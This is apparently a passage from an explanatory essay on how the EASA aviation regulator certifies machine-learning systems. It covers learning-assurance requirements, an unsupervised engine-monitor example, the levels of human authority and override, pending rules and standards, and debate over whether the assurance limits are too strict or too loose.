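EASA calls its wider set of requirements "learning assurance". Developers must show, with a suitable level of confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. They must also show that the resulting system meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust.

Conventional aviation development follows a V shape. Engineers break the requirements down into parts, then test the parts and assemble them. Cima and colleagues describe a W-shaped process that adds steps in the middle. The developers prepare the data, plan the training and train the model. They verify the trained model, convert it for the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion may have changed its behaviour. Finally, they carry out an independent check that they used the data correctly throughout.

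The first version of this process was for supervised learning, and EASA's 2024 paper adds only an initial set of objectives for unsupervised learning. The engine monitor is an example of how the main requirements change when the data has no labels.

**Data and operating conditions.** EASA wants data that are correct, complete and representative. As at the water plant, somebody has to confirm that the "normal" data contain no faults. To judge completeness, developers need the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the model is meant to work. A domain with five altitude bands, four temperature bands, three engine ages and four phases of flight has 240 combinations. Developers can count the unlabelled flights in each combination. Showing that the error rate is below 1 percent in every combination is much harder, because each needs 300 checked cases with no errors, or 72,000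 in total.

Training should be stable, meaning that it gives much the same result when the data change slightly. The developers could train ten monitors on different samples of flights and compare the flights they flag. The comparison needs no labels, and large disagreements would be a good reason to reject the design. Agreement would be weaker evidence in the design's favor, because monitors with the same objective can all miss the same problems.

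**Robustness** means that small disturbances to the input don't change the output much. If a vibration sensor is accurate to 1 percent, developers can shift its readings by 1 percent and see whether alarms appear or vanish. This test needs no labels either. But a monitor that never raises an alarm would pass, so developers also need readings from engines with known faults.

For explainability, EASA asks for information that people can understand, with detail and timing suited to the person who needs it. A pilot can do little with an anomaly score of 0.87 but could act on a message that vibration in the left engine is unusually high for the current thrust. Engineers and accident investigators need more detail, such as which sensors and frequencies produced the score. A monitor trained on unlabelled data has no names for faults, so somebody has to write the pilot's messages and check that they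 match what the monitor responds to.

EASA wants systems to record data for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigation. For an unsupervised model, the recordings can also supply the missing labels. If the aircraft stores each score with the readings and the model version, mechanics who later inspect the engine can check whether the monitor was right. But if one flight in 5,000 has a fault, it takes about 150,000 flights to record 30 faults, and a monitor that caught all 30 could still miss up to 10 percent of faults.

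All these results depend on operational data resembling the test data. Cima and colleagues therefore consider it essential to check that incoming data fit the distribution identified during development. But the monitors that do this are often unsupervised models. Under EASA's limits, a supervised detector could qualify for level C, while the unsupervised monitor checking its inputs could not go above level D. If the safety case relied on the monitor to stop level C errors, the developer would need a conventional monitor, like the position checks on Cofer's taxiing aircraft.

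### Who decides and who can override

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority humans keep, as well as by how much harm the system could cause. The table applies EASA's levels to a hypothetical system that helps an aircraft taxi.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Who can override | The taxiing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The pilot | Not needed, because the pilot does everything | Highlights the centreline on a display |
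| 1B | The pilot, with advice | Not needed, because the pilot can ignore the advice | Suggests steering left |
| 2A | The pilot, or the system under the pilot's direction | The pilot, at any time | Steers along the pilot's chosen route |
| 2B | The pilot and the system together | The pilot, at any time | Works out a new route with the pilot when a taxiway closes, then follows it |
| 3A | The system | A person who monitors it remotely | Taxis with nobody at the controls |
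| 3B | The system | Nobody during operation | Taxis without anyone monitoring it |

A newer EASA summary (2026) adds Level 0, for software that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or influencing a decision.

A system's level of authority is separate from its level of assurance. A display at Level 1A leaves every decision to the pilot, but if it draws the centreline in the wrong place in fog, the pilot may follow it off the taxiway. A Level 3 system has more authority but might perform a harmless task. EASA uses both scales to decide how many of its objectives a developer must meet, but always requires a full initial analysis of safety, security and ethics.

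The right to override doesn't ensure that anyone will use it in time, as the Tempe crash showed. In its 2026 summary, EASA tells regulators that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough and that regulators should ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. For example, a pilot who sees only an engine anomaly score has no independent way to check it.

According to the 2024 paper, the user remains accountable for the operation at Level 2. EASA left Level 3 for later partly because giving a system full authority raises the question of who is accountable.

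### From guidance to rules

The concept paper is meant as a basis for binding rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking project, says the work will build on Issue 02. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07. EASA expects the proposal's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI to maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2.

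The proposed rules include unsupervised learning but may well keep the lower ceiling on its assurance level, because the project builds on Issue 02. EASA's public summaries of the proposal don't mention the ceiling. According to secondary accounts, the proposal excludes online learning and functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The summaries don't mention those exclusions either, so the exclusions are best treated as unconfirmed.

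The consultation closed in March 2026. EASA had not published its responses to the comments by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. When EASA issued its first guidance, Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reported that final rules would follow by 2026 for Levels 1 and 2 and by 2028 for Level 3. The 2026 date now looks hard to meet. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* gives 2024 to 2027 for the phase that includes rulemaking.

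EASA (2026) has released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper, on which comments closed on 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement learning, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial blog post about the draft's opening chapters, an independent "operational oversight system" could take over monitoring at Level 3. If that system were also a model trained without labels, it could share the blind spots of the model it monitored.

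Manufacturers also need an agreed method for meeting the rules. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on one since 2019. Its draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only supervised learning in models that don't change after deployment. A developer of an unsupervised engine monitor might therefore meet EASA's level D limit but find no method in the standard for showing compliance.

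For supervised learning, the draft allows assurance levels up to IDAL C, AL 3 and SWAL 2, while EASA's 2024 paper accepts IDAL C but bars AL 3 and SWAL 2. An air traffic system could therefore follow the standard and still exceed EASA's limit. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, the committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026 and to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in a second issue.

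The committee presented these plans at a technical meeting of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has long accepted industry software standards as a way to show compliance, so the omission of unsupervised learning could affect American manufacturers too. The draft would also give them no way to show compliance for a model that keeps learning in flight.

### Too strict or too loose

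A manufacturer could object that EASA's limits depend on how a model learned instead of how well it performs. Suppose two engine monitors make equally few errors on the same 18,400 labelled cases. The supervised one could qualify for level C, while the unsupervised one would have to stay at level D. The objection is good where a suitable labelled test exists. But the test covers only a sample of operating conditions, and the training objective affects what the monitor does in the rest. Training on labels at least pushes a model to represent the faults that matter, although the supervised networks that used the presence of people to recognise fish show that this pressure can be too weak.

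Strict limits can also keep useful systems out of aircraft. EASA says some AI applications bring safety benefits that conventional methods could not achieve. According to the blog post, the draft of Issue 03 would let a system with a demonstrated net safety benefit drop one assurance level, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This could help a monitor that finds faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. It would also reduce the evidence required about the monitor's own errors, so the evidence for its benefit would have to be very good.

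The limits may also be too loose, because the boundary between the two kinds of learning is unclear. EASA notes that developers can combine them. A developer might, for example, add a small classifier trained with labels to an encoder trained on unlabelled video. If EASA treated this system as supervised, the system could qualify for level C even if nobody had examined its encoder for shortcuts. If EASA applied the lower ceiling to any system with such an encoder, it would exclude many modern vision models from level C, however thoroughly their developers had tested them. Lao's checklist would at least show the regulator which case it was dealing with.

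A level D system can also become more important than its developers intended. The engine monitor is at level D because the crew still has the ordinary warnings. If pilots find the monitor reliable, they may pay less attention to the other instruments, and a fault the monitor misses could then have more than minor consequences. People in the industry seem wary of AI more generally. Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation* reports that about two-thirds of the professionals surveyed had reservations, though average acceptance across eight scenarios was 4.4 out of 7.

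EASA says it will revisit its limits as it gains experience. A fleet of 500 aircraft carrying the same frozen model, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate 1.5 million hours a year. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 hours, the figure for level C, would take 300,000 failure-free hours, or about ten weeks. Showing the rate for level B would take 20 years, and the rate for level A would take 2,000. Experience in service could therefore support a move from level D to level C, but not much beyond that on its own. The ten-week estimate also assumes that somebody notices every failure, but failures at level D cause little harm, so crews and mechanics may not report them all.
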